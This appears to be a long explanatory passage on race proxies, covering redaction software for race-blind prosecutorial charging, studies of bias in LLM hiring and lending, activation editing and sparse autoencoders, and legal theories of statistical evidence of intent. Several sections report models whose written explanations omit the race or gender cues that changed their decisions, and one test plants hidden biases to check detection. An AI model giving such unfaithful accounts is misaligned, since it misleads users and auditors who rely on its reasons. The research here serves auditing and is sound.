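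In 2025, 17 offices completed race-blind reviews of 119,030 cases with bc2, nearly half of them in Los Angeles. Offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports the software processed. The denominator appears to include Los Angeles, although the office there did not break down its failed reviews. With Los Angeles excluded, the 1,138 reported cases are about 1.6% of the total. Both rates also leave out any failures that prosecutors did not notice.

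### Guessing race from what remains

A narrative can pass this test and still reveal the arrested person's race. Walia and colleagues therefore also measured residual predictability, which is how well someone could still guess that person's race after redaction. Having experienced prosecutors read the narratives and guess would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers used a language model, Grok 4.3. Most of the other models they tried tended not to make strong guesses about race.

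They gave Grok a long list of channels through which a narrative might reveal race, and asked about each separately instead of asking for one overall guess. The channels included names, skin tone, hair, neighbourhood, clothing, accent, religion, employment, vehicles, pets and brands. Grok scored each channel present in a narrative from 0 to 100, where 50 meant no evidence either way and higher scores meant evidence that the arrested person was not White.

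The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict from these scores whether the arrested person was White. They used 1,445 reports that named a single arrested person and recorded that person's race. About 55% of those arrested were White and 36% were Black. The researchers predicted race in each report using a model fitted to all the others. They simulated redaction by dropping the scores for the channels it would remove and refitting the model.

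Prosecutors know which county they work in, and in some counties that is already a strong clue to race. The researchers therefore calculated the model's AUC by comparing only reports from the same county.

| Information available | AUC within a county | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full narrative | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| After the redactions the law requires | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
| After bc2's redactions | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
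| Baseline: mainly the county's demographics and the alleged offence | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

The baseline represents what a prosecutor can hardly avoid knowing. The full narrative adds 0.292 to it, and 0.173 of that, or 59%, remains after the legally required redactions. bc2 also redacts locations and further physical details, which removes another 0.075, or 43.1% of the remaining signal (calculated from unrounded figures). About a third of the original signal is still left, in details such as clothing, employment and vehicles.

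The intervals for the law's redactions and bc2's overlap slightly, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers also removed locations and physical details together, so the 43.1% doesn't show how much each contributed.

Dropping scores only approximates redacting text. It assumes the software removes every item it targets, so real redacted narratives may reveal more about race than these figures suggest. But Grok scored clothing and employment after reading narratives that still contained names. If the names affected those scores, the figures overstate how much race information the other channels carry.

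The list of channels may also be incomplete. To check this, the researchers converted each unredacted narrative into 256 numbers that summarise its meaning, and trained a more flexible model on them. It reached an AUC of only 0.673, compared with 0.821 from Grok's scores. The researchers suspect the sample was too small for the model to learn much from these numbers. The check therefore can't show whether the list leaves out any important clues.

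How much a redacted report reveals also depends on who is guessing. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier version of the software in the San Francisco pilot. A member of the team read the redacted reports and tried to identify which involved a Black suspect, achieving an AUC of 0.65 or 0.70 depending on the task. A machine-learning model given the same information reached 0.75. The alleged offences alone gave 0.63, and a model with the full reports reached 0.92. Experienced prosecutors might do better than the team member because they know the local area.

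Harvard Kennedy School's project page *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction* describes the pilot software as hiding race "close to the theoretical limit". That limit is set by what the alleged offence itself reveals about race, which a report can't hide without hiding the offence. Similarly, a representation with no information about race can't perfectly predict a disease that is more common in one racial group. The page's description fits the results from the human reader in San Francisco better than it fits the later results. In the 2026 test, race could still be predicted from bc2's redacted reports with an AUC about 0.1 above the baseline.

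Walia and colleagues built bc2, decided which extra clues it should remove, and designed the test that found those removals useful, so they had an obvious interest in the result. However, they published their code and their instructions to the models, so others can repeat the tests, and they reported a finding unfavorable to bc2, that some signal of race remained after its redactions. An outside team could improve on the evidence by having people check many more long reports and by asking prosecutors to guess race from text that bc2 has actually redacted.

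### What redaction can cost

Walia and colleagues' two tests would not penalise software for removing too much, because one counts the items left behind and the other measures how well race can be guessed. Software that deleted every word would do perfectly on both, though the report would be useless. The program checks for changes outside the brackets, but an unnecessary bracket could still hide a relevant fact. In the San Francisco pilot, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compared the software's work with a person's on 30 narratives and found that about 7% of what the software removed should have stayed.

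Some clues to race are also evidence. Walia and colleagues think that a victim's words in African-American Vernacular English should usually stay as spoken, so that the prosecutor has an unaltered account. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues kept each person's sex for a similar reason, as it can help a prosecutor judge whether a fight was mutual. Location could also be evidence, for instance if a suspect's story depends on how far apart two places are.

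Prosecutors using bc2 in 2025 gave "redacted narrative hard to read" as a reason for abandoning a blind review 751 times, including 418 times in Monterey County. A more common reason, given 3,680 times, was that the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information. Software also can't easily remove race from photographs and video. Poggio explains that offices can hold such evidence back for the second review or exclude the case from the process.

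The full second review limits the harm a bad redaction can do, but it also means that prosecutors usually learn the suspect's race before they make their final decision. They must explain any change from their first decision, which is supposed to discourage them from letting race affect the final one.

### Whether blinding changes decisions

Hiding race can reduce bias in charging only if prosecutors are biased when they can see it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019), in *Race and Class*, gave prosecutors invented cases in which the defendant's race varied and, according to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, found no evidence of racial bias in the charging decisions. But a study of 36,659 people in the federal system traced much of the difference between Black and white defendants' sentences to the initial charges.

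In San Francisco, prosecutors charged 57% of the roughly 400 felony cases they first reviewed blind, and 52% of other cases. The comparison was not fully random, because supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the blind review. After adjusting for the offence, the suspect's record and the prosecutor, the researchers estimated that blind review multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9, but the 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.4 is compatible with a fairly large effect in either direction. The office's earlier decisions had shown little sign of unequal treatment, so there may have been little for blinding to correct.

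The San Diego Deputy District Attorneys Association used the pilot to argue against the bill, telling the Senate Committee on Public Safety that the bill would cost millions to address a problem that might not exist. Yolo County, which adopted the software in 2021, also found no statistically significant difference in charging by race, according to Poggio. Its district attorney, Jeff Reisig, still thinks the system builds public trust.

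San Francisco's prosecutors were harsher at the blind stage, when they favoured charging in 68% of cases. After seeing the full file, they changed their decision in 144 of 416 cases, more often to drop a case than to pursue it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may have felt less sympathy for unnamed suspects, expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence, or wanted to avoid explaining a later switch from dismissal to charge. If removing names does reduce sympathy, redaction could harm suspects of every race.

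A much larger trial, also titled *Blind Justice*, should give better evidence. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered it and planned to randomly assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to blind or ordinary review. It is designed mainly to test whether blind review narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they had recently concluded a randomised trial of race-blind charging, and that its findings might complicate the results they were reporting.

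Even a successful trial would not address racial differences in who gets arrested. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender in Alameda County, told Poggio that cases still come from "overpoliced neighborhoods that are predominantly Black and brown". Some public defenders want prosecutors to consider race as a mitigating factor, which prosecutors can't do while it is hidden.

### Following the list and missing the purpose

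An office can redact everything on California's list and still give its prosecutors reports that reveal a good deal about race. After the required redactions, a prosecutor who guessed as well as Walia and colleagues' model could compare reports on one White and one non-White suspect from her county and identify the non-White suspect about 70% of the time. The list covers the most direct clues to race, but an address or a hairstyle can also suggest it. A lender has the same problem if it deletes the race column but keeps the postcode.

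Staff can apply a list by hand, and an outsider can check whether they did. A law that instead limited how predictable race could be would be harder to apply, because the result depends on the model, the county and the baseline used. An office could comply one year and fail the next only because someone had built a better model.

It makes more sense to keep the list for everyday work and use predictability tests to decide what belongs on it. Walia and colleagues suggest that California consider adding locations and more physical descriptions to the list. Offices don't have to wait for the state, since the guidelines already allow them to remove indirect clues.

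The California Department of Justice says the law aims to reduce the potential for unconscious bias to influence the first charging decision. How well race can be predicted from a redacted report is only an indirect measure of this. A clue that helps a statistical model may have no effect on a busy prosecutor, and redaction could make race harder to predict without reducing bias. Walia and colleagues point out that where most suspects belong to one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor who can't see race may assume that every suspect belongs to it and treat them all more harshly. Comparing charging decisions with and without redaction could detect this, but testing how well race can be guessed would not.

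## Résumés that name a college: finding and changing race inside a language model

An employer can remove names from résumés, but the college is harder to remove because it is a qualification. It can also suggest the applicant's race, as Morehouse College does because most of its students are Black. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such clues affect how language models screen job applicants, and whether editing a model's activations can prevent this.

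### Paired résumés with a realistic employer

For a paired-input test, Karvonen and Marks made copies of 111 real résumés for information technology jobs. The copies differed only in the applicant's name and pronouns, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. They then asked each model whether to interview the applicant.

Earlier studies had found that models stop discriminating in such tests if the prompt tells them not to. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this under the same simple conditions. With anti-bias instructions, four open models, whose weights anyone can download, had racial gaps of less than two percentage points.

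They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. They kept the anti-bias instructions, but the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Differences in interview rates reached 12 points when averaged over four versions of the instructions, and 15 points for individual versions.

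Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page, so that language probably didn't cause them. A ban on influence forbids such gaps whichever group benefits, and one of the four instructions told the models not to favour historically disadvantaged groups.

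Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the researchers asked the commercial models to write a short explanation before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. So an employer that tests its prompt and later rewrites the job description can't rely on the earlier test result.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and found that none of the model's explanations mentioned either. In one case, its explanation for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that her military experience was transferable. Its explanation for rejecting "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, was partly that his experience was mostly military. Each explanation would look reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other.

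### Four colleges

For the college test, the researchers removed the names and added a line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard in Washington or Morehouse in Atlanta) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory, in the same two cities). The models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse. Across this test and another that used names and a highly selective job at General Motors, the gaps reached 7.6 points.

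This doesn't prove that the models responded to race. Karvonen and Marks chose colleges of broadly similar standing, but acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus. Morehouse is also a men's college. To find out more, the researchers changed the models' activations.

### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Their method, called affine concept editing, needs examples of text about people from each group. Karvonen and Marks took these from artificial decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues had published in 2023, not from the résumés. The procedure at each layer has four steps:

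1. Average the activations over all the text about each group. Call the two averages *r*₊ and *r*₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each entry by σ, the standard deviation of that unit's activations: *d* = (*r*₊ − *r*₋) / (σ + 0.0001). The small constant prevents division by zero. Then rescale *d* to length one and call the result *u*.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction: *b* = ½(⟨*r*₊, *u*⟩ + ⟨*r*₋, *u*⟩), where ⟨*r*, *u*⟩ is how far *r* lies along *u*.
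4. While the model reads a résumé, replace each activation vector *v* with *v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*.

Because *u* has length one, ⟨*v*′, *u*⟩ = ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) = *b*. If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 7, every value along it becomes 5. Karvonen and Marks calculate separate directions for race and gender and subtract both corrections at every layer and every token (a word or part of a word).

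The midpoint matters because zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. In early trials, setting the position to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Scaling by σ gives more weight to units that separate the groups reliably, but it also stops the edit from equalising the group averages. Suppose the averages differ by 4 in one unit and 1 in another, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. The scaled difference is (1, 2), up to the tiny constant. Removing everything along that direction leaves the averages differing by (2.8, −1.4), so a probe could still tell the groups apart. LEACE, the erasure method used on chest X-rays, does equalise the averages. Karvonen and Marks aimed only to stop race and gender from affecting the decision.

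### The remaining bias and the cost

The edit worked well by that standard. It usually reduced gaps in the realistic tests to below one percentage point, and always to below 2.5, including in the college test. The table shows the side effects, with general ability measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
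|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The interview rates are for the realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in them mainly to correcting bias, but that seems doubtful for the smaller Gemma-3 model. If the edit had only moved the two groups' rates to their midpoint, the average would have stayed the same. It rose by 13.5 points, which suggests that the edit also made the model more lenient towards everyone. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

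### Why the edit is evidence about race

The directions came from text that used names to signal race and had nothing to do with these four colleges. Even so, the edit based on them nearly eliminated the gap. It should have left the gap roughly unchanged if the models had favoured Howard and Morehouse for a reason unrelated to race, such as their academic focus. This suggests that the college name affected decisions through some of the same activations as a name like Tamika.

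According to Johnson's account of proxies, a model that represents race and uses it discriminates, whatever the history of its inputs. This experiment comes closer to finding such a model than a paired-input test alone could. A lawyer could also use it to answer an employer's claim that the software responded only to the quality of the college.

But names associated with Black and white Americans can also suggest social class, as colleges can, so the edit may have removed the influence of class as well as race. The edit also changes every layer at once, so it could disturb other calculations the preference depended on. And outsiders can use it only on open models, because they can't edit the activations of GPT-4o or Claude.

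### A university on a mortgage application

A university name also affected lending, this time usually to the disadvantage of Black applicants. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five open models what interest rate to charge on 197 simulated mortgage applications. They submitted each application twice, changing only the applicant's stated race. In another version, they left out race and named either Howard or Brigham Young University (BYU), where less than 1% of students identify as Black.

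The table shows how much more the models charged the Black applicant or the Howard graduate, on average, when the application also included income, credit score and other financial details. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Model | Race stated | University named |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 basis points | 4 basis points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 1 |
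| Command R | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 12 |

Three of the university gaps exceed the 6.5 basis points that an earlier study found in human lending decisions after similar financial controls. The models tested were leading open models in July 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The universities are also less well matched than the four colleges in the hiring test. Nearly all BYU students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so the comparison changes the applicant's likely religion as well as race.

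To look for race inside the models, Cook and Kazinnik wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white". They recorded the difference in activations for each pair and extracted the main direction these differences shared. They then measured how strongly each word of an application aligned with that direction. The alignment was strongest at the university's name and weak elsewhere. They conclude that mentioning the university activates the same layers as mentioning race explicitly.

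That is evidence that the models associate the universities with race, but not that they use the association to set interest rates. The study maps Mistral v0.3's internal response to race in the most detail, and that model's average university gap was only one basis point once it had the full financial information.

Cook and Kazinnik also tried to correct the models by adding a multiple of the race direction to the activations, choosing the multiple that brought the two groups' interest rates closest together. This reduced the gaps by about a third on average and by 72% at best. For the university version with full details, the average size of the gap fell from 16.2 to 7.0 basis points in Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 22.1 to 17.4 in Command R.

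This correction would be hard for a lender to use because it changes the activations for only one group's applications. The lender would have to know each applicant's race and deliberately process applications differently based on it. Karvonen and Marks avoid this problem by applying the same rule to everyone.

### Biases missing from the written reasons

Both studies began with a guess about which attributes to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of attributes too. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might affect the decision. Language models then write two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite, and the model under test decides on both.

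To tell a bias from chance, they use McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs where the decision changed. Let *n*₊ be the number of applications accepted only with the feature, and *n*₋ the number accepted only without it. In its usual form, the test computes

(*n*₊ − *n*₋)² / (*n*₊ + *n*₋).

If 100 decisions change, 65 in one direction and 35 in the other, the test statistic is 9. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about three times in a thousand. A split of 52 to 48 gives 0.16, a value that chance would often produce. Testing many features makes a false alarm more likely, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of features.

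Another language model then reads the reasons given for the changed decisions. A feature counts as an unmentioned bias if no more than 30% of those decisions cite it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

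Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, where they reused Karvonen and Marks's résumés, five models had gender biases that their reasoning didn't mention, and five had unmentioned racial biases. All the gender biases they found across the three tasks favoured women, and all the racial or ethnic ones favoured minorities. The hiring effects were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points, smaller than in Karvonen and Marks's study, possibly because these models always wrote out their reasoning first.

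The search also found features that nobody had chosen in advance. QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description didn't list it as a requirement. Both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any such systematic effect and leave others to judge whether it is unfair. A lender might defend a preference for clear writing, but it could disadvantage immigrants.

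To test the method, researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features without saying so. The method caught 85% of the planted biases, but it can miss any feature that the first language model doesn't propose. It also doesn't detect when a model gives a known proxy as its reason instead of the attribute itself, which is a serious gap for an auditor looking for proxies.

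The method tests whether a model's explanations mention what influenced its decisions, not whether the model complied with a ban on that influence. It found no unmentioned biases in Grok 4.1 Fast's admissions decisions, mainly because the model's explanations discussed applicants' demographics so openly. Some of them counted an applicant's background as a point in their favour. A company checking for racial influence should therefore examine the paired decisions before any biases the model mentions are filtered out.

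### One group, several cues

Most of these experiments signal race in only one or two ways. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of cue: names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements of identity. They sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, asking whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer had broken the law. Race and gender were irrelevant to the correct answer.

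The kind of cue affected the answers more than the group it indicated. For each prompt, the researchers measured how a cue changed the answer. These changes had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and white users when the kind of cue was the same, and an average correlation of 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same race.

Conclusions about bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the model appeared to favour Black users with at least one cue and to do the opposite with another, by more than sampling error could explain. About a third of the racial comparisons differed in direction from most cues for the same model and task. An auditor who tested only names could have certified a model that treats people differently by dialect.

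An edit aimed at race might miss the effect of dialect. When asked to guess users' race, OLMo 2 never classified someone writing in African-American Vernacular English as Black, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models. A model's stated guess is an imperfect guide to what it represents internally, but the result suggests that dialect can affect an answer without the model first inferring race. The model might be responding to grammar or informality. An intent-based definition would hardly count this as using race, but Black users would still be affected.

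Giving the model the correct attribute doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who stated their identity and then discussed interests stereotypically associated with another group. In one example, a user told Gemma 2 that he was male and later talked about designing clothes, and the model began treating him as a woman. All three models they tested made this kind of mistake about gender. Such mistakes would violate a ban on substitution, since a person's own statement is much better evidence of gender than a hobby. Using a probe to steer the activations towards the stated identity largely countered the effect.

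### Changing one signal and disturbing another

Some researchers edit individual neurons instead of a direction across a whole layer. Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for race-linked neurons in three models in *Tracing the Latent Threads*. They trained probes for race on clinical notes and selected neurons in the last four layers whose outputs pointed in similar directions. One set of neurons came from notes that stated the patient's race, and the other from notes with indirect clues such as the patient's language or country of origin.

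The researchers then asked the models to infer patients' race from indirect clues alone. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. To see which neurons contributed to such errors, they multiplied the size of activations by five and made them all negative.

Changing the neurons linked to explicit racial labels eliminated each model's most common error among the cases tested. Changing the neurons linked to indirect clues left some of the error, even though the notes contained no other clues. Hu and colleagues suggest that many parts of a network can process an indirect clue, so the rest of the network compensates when a few neurons change. Neurons linked to explicit labels are closer to where the network produces its answer.

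The success with explicit labels is weaker evidence than it seems. The models had three races to choose from, so pushing a model away from "Asian" could produce the correct answer partly by elimination. With a factor of −20, Qwen 2.5 gave no usable answer 63% of the time. The models were also asked to name a race, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model used race to recommend a treatment. A hospital could suppress the word "Asian" in a model's output while the underlying clue continued to affect its advice.

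An edit can also affect attributes that the auditor meant to leave alone. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (August 2026) studied conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age and then asked for film recommendations. They compared activations in five models with those from matching conversations without the hints. For the hints that changed recommendations most consistently, larger differences in activations correlated with larger changes in the recommended films, with coefficients as high as 0.87.

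They then used three of the models to try removing one attribute's direction from conversations that hinted at two. In 7 of 18 settings, this significantly reduced the share of films stereotypically linked to the target attribute. The share linked to the other attribute stayed the same in only three of those seven. Removing gender from Mistral lowered gender-linked films by 17 percentage points and barely affected race-linked ones. But removing race from Qwen3-8B lowered race-linked films by 13 points and age-linked films by 10.

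An edit of the same size along a random direction had almost no effect on race-linked films in Qwen3-8B, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. Yan and colleagues multiply the component along the direction by 1 − α, so the strongest edits did more than remove the signal. Some of the largest effects came at α = 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. An employer whose edit removes race but changes how the model responds to age could replace one violation with another. Removing age might also remove a useful protection when a child asks about films.

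### Sparse autoencoders as an audit tool

All these edits start from labelled examples of the attribute. A *sparse autoencoder* promises a more open-ended search, because it divides a model's activations into thousands of candidate features without any labels. It is a small network that turns an activation vector *h* into a longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original:

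*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + constant.

Each *z* is the strength of one feature, and each *d* is that feature's direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, in the hope that each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. An auditor could list the features active on a résumé, find those related to race, and switch them off.

Karvonen and Marks tried a version of this to predict which models would become biased in realistic settings. They ranked features by their estimated effect on the choice between "yes" and "no", and saw a possible link between the number of race and gender features near the top of the ranking and how biased the model later became. They drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. They also tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, but got inconsistent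 results.

A feature that is more active when a behaviour occurs may not cause that behaviour. Suppose features A and B always have the same strength in an auditor's sample of résumés, and the model's score is always twice that strength. The formulas 2A, 2B and A + B fit the data equally well. Lowering A alone by one unit would lower the score by 2, 0 or 1, depending on which formula the model uses.

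*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. Ordinary inputs only show how the output varies along the combinations of activations they produce. Without further assumptions about the model, correlations, probe weights and similar scores can't determine the size or even the direction of an edit's effect if the edit moves the activations outside those combinations.

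The remedy is to predict an edit's effect from the model's own gradients. For a planned edit Δ(*h*) and an output *F*, Guo and colleagues average Δ(*h*) · ∇*F*(*h*) over the inputs, where the gradient ∇*F* measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation. When they removed single features, gradient predictions had the right sign in 91–97% of cases where the removal had an effect, compared with only 17–35% for predictions from linear probes. None of these experiments concerned race, but the proof also applies to a search for race features. Running the edit remains the final check, because a gradient describes only small changes exactly.

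In *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished dangerous medical triage cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.98, although the model detected only 65 of 144 dangerous cases. A sparse autoencoder had 3,695 features significantly associated with danger, but setting the top 20 to their levels in correctly detected cases changed none of the decisions about those 144 patients.

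This is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in general. The researchers trained theirs on only 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at a time, so it was not very sparse. But the result shows that an auditor could compile a long list of significant features and still find nothing that controls the decision.

The results also depend on how the auditor selects and removes features. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tried to remove gender from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They measured how far the balance of men and women in its search results differed from that in the whole collection, with zero meaning no difference. The score was 0.114 before any edit. A standard method, which chose features with a probe and switched them off, raised it to 0.260. Choosing features by how much their distributions differed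 between men and women, and removing their combined direction, reduced it to 0.035 but made the model less accurate at classifying hair colour. A gentler version preserved that accuracy and gave a score of 0.079. They did not address the risk that reducing one bias would increase another.

### What a pass would certify

Suppose an employer tests its screening model on 1,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, and no decision changes. The employer can then be 95% confident that such a name change affects fewer than about 0.3% of decisions on similar résumés. This bound is useful, but it applies only to the names, prompt and model version tested.

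A model can pass McNemar's test even when applicants' names affect many of its decisions. If changing the name helps 60 Black applicants and harms 60 others, the interview rates match and the model passes, although changing the name changed 120 outcomes. The auditor should therefore report how many decisions changed as well as the difference in rates. Some models give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor should also submit identical copies of each résumé to see how many decisions change by chance.

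If the employer then edits the race direction and the model's decisions stay the same, that is further evidence that the model doesn't rely on that direction. The model may still contain information about race, and dialect or an untested college may still affect its decisions. The employer could also face a disparate-impact claim if interview rates still differed by race among real applicants.

A failed test is easier to interpret. If changing only the name on résumés changes interview rates by more than chance can explain, the name has influenced decisions, even if the model's written reasons seem sensible. If only the college changes, the employer can still argue that the model was judging the education. That defence is weaker if an edit to the model's internals, learned from names, closes the gap, especially if random edits of the same size do not.

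## Judging intent from words and conduct

A court trying a shopper for theft needs evidence of her intent, because walking out with an unpaid item is theft only if she meant to steal it. This differs from hiring without regard to race, which requires no evidence of anyone's race. In the theft case, intent is the protected attribute and ought to decide the outcome, as age does for a young man at the border and combatant status does for a person in war. The rule that matters in such cases is therefore a ban on substituting a proxy for the attribute itself.

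### Labels for a mental state

Nobody can observe an intention directly, so the court infers it from what the shopper did, what she said and what reasons she had. A camera at the door would record much the same movement whether she meant to take the item or forgot she had it. She probably meant to take it if she hid it under her coat, but she may have forgotten it if she carried it in plain view while arguing on the phone.

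A model that predicts intent is trained on labelled cases, and each label records someone's earlier judgement. A model trained on convictions learns to predict convictions, including wrongful ones. If the labels are instead the suspicions of store detectives who singled out teenagers, the model learns to flag teenagers. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, but often nothing later shows what a shopper intended, so a wrong label may never be corrected.

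Another problem is that data sets for chatbot safety usually label the request, not the person. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), for example, took its "harmful" and "harmless" labels from the data sets that supplied its requests. A pest controller and a poisoner can type the same question. If 990 of every 1,000 people who send a certain message mean harm, a model that receives only the message has to give all 1,000 the same score, so it cannot pick out the ten who mean no harm.

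### The gatecrasher

Philosophers and lawyers have a standard example with the same numbers. A thousand people attend an event at a stadium, and only ten of them bought tickets. The organisers sue John, and their only evidence about him is that he was there. The probability that he got in without paying is 99%, far more than a civil court normally requires, yet most people think the court should not find against him. According to the philosopher Ross, psychologists have found the same reluctance in people who are not philosophers.

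The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argues that what people miss in such cases is a causal link between the evidence and the fact. In her main example, a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. Red Cab ran six of every ten taxis in town, and that is the only evidence against the company. Thomson describes three kinds of further evidence that would supply a link:

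- A witness says the taxi looked red. The taxi's being red would explain why it looked that way.
- Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening, which turned into a drunken brawl. The party would explain the accident.
- A red taxi with a drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on. The driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes.

Red Cab's market share neither explains the accident nor results from it. Thomson argues that without a causal link, a jury that reaches the right verdict is lucky, and that it is unjust to impose liability by luck. A higher probability doesn't solve this problem. In another of her examples, two men independently shoot at a third, and one pellet kills him. One of the shooters, Tice, fired 95 of the 100 pellets, but Thomson would still be uneasy about convicting him of murder on that figure alone.

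Thomson grants the common reply that all evidence may be probabilistic, since a witness who says the taxi was red is also right only some of the time. But we can use statistics about witnesses to judge how confident to be that the taxi's colour caused the testimony, while the market share is not evidence of any such cause. Some statistics do count as individualized evidence of intent, in her sense. If an organisation's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and the organisation's rejection of a particular applicant.

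Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, replace the causal link with a counterfactual one. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. They compare a 70% reliable witness who says that a Blue Bus vehicle caused an accident with the fact that Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses. If the vehicle had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said something else, but Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses. Likewise, if John had bought a ticket, the figures for the crowd would be practically the same and the court would still find against him.

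Enoch and colleagues do not think this is enough to justify a legal rule. They ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They call preferring the first "knowledge fetishism", a charge that *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* returns to.

Enoch and colleagues also make a practical argument about incentives, adapted from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. If courts rely on the make-up of the crowd, John will lose whether or not he buys a ticket, so he might as well climb the fence. A law that punishes people regardless of what they do gives them no reason to obey it. Enoch and colleagues concede that this argument also seems to count against evidence of motive, which courts use without much worry. This makes the argument awkward to apply to intent, because motive is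 one of the main ways to establish intent.

Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* offers counterexamples to both accounts and argues that they implausibly rule out wrongful convictions in which nobody was at fault. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) questions whether reasons unrelated to accuracy can show that statistics are insufficient to establish legal responsibility. Courts are also inconsistent. They commonly accept purely statistical evidence when people sue over illnesses from toxic substances, as *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out.

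### What the dispute implies for a learned feature

Suppose an insurer's fraud-detection model has learned two useful features. One is high when the claimant lives in a district with many past frauds, and the other is high when someone has altered the figures on a receipt. For Thomson, the second is individualized evidence because an intention to deceive would explain the alteration. Living in the district has no such link to this claimant's intent. Sensitivity gives the same result, since an honest claimant would live at the same address but would probably have sent an unaltered receipt. Someone who thinks only probability matters would accept either feature if it were accurate enough.

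The rate at which the system flags honest people with the same background is a rough statistical counterpart to sensitivity, and an auditor can measure it. In the stadium, a court that finds against everyone is right 99% of the time but wrong about every ticket-holder. Reporting only the overall accuracy would hide this. To measure how often the system flags honest people, the auditor needs people known to be honest, which brings back the problem of labelling intent.

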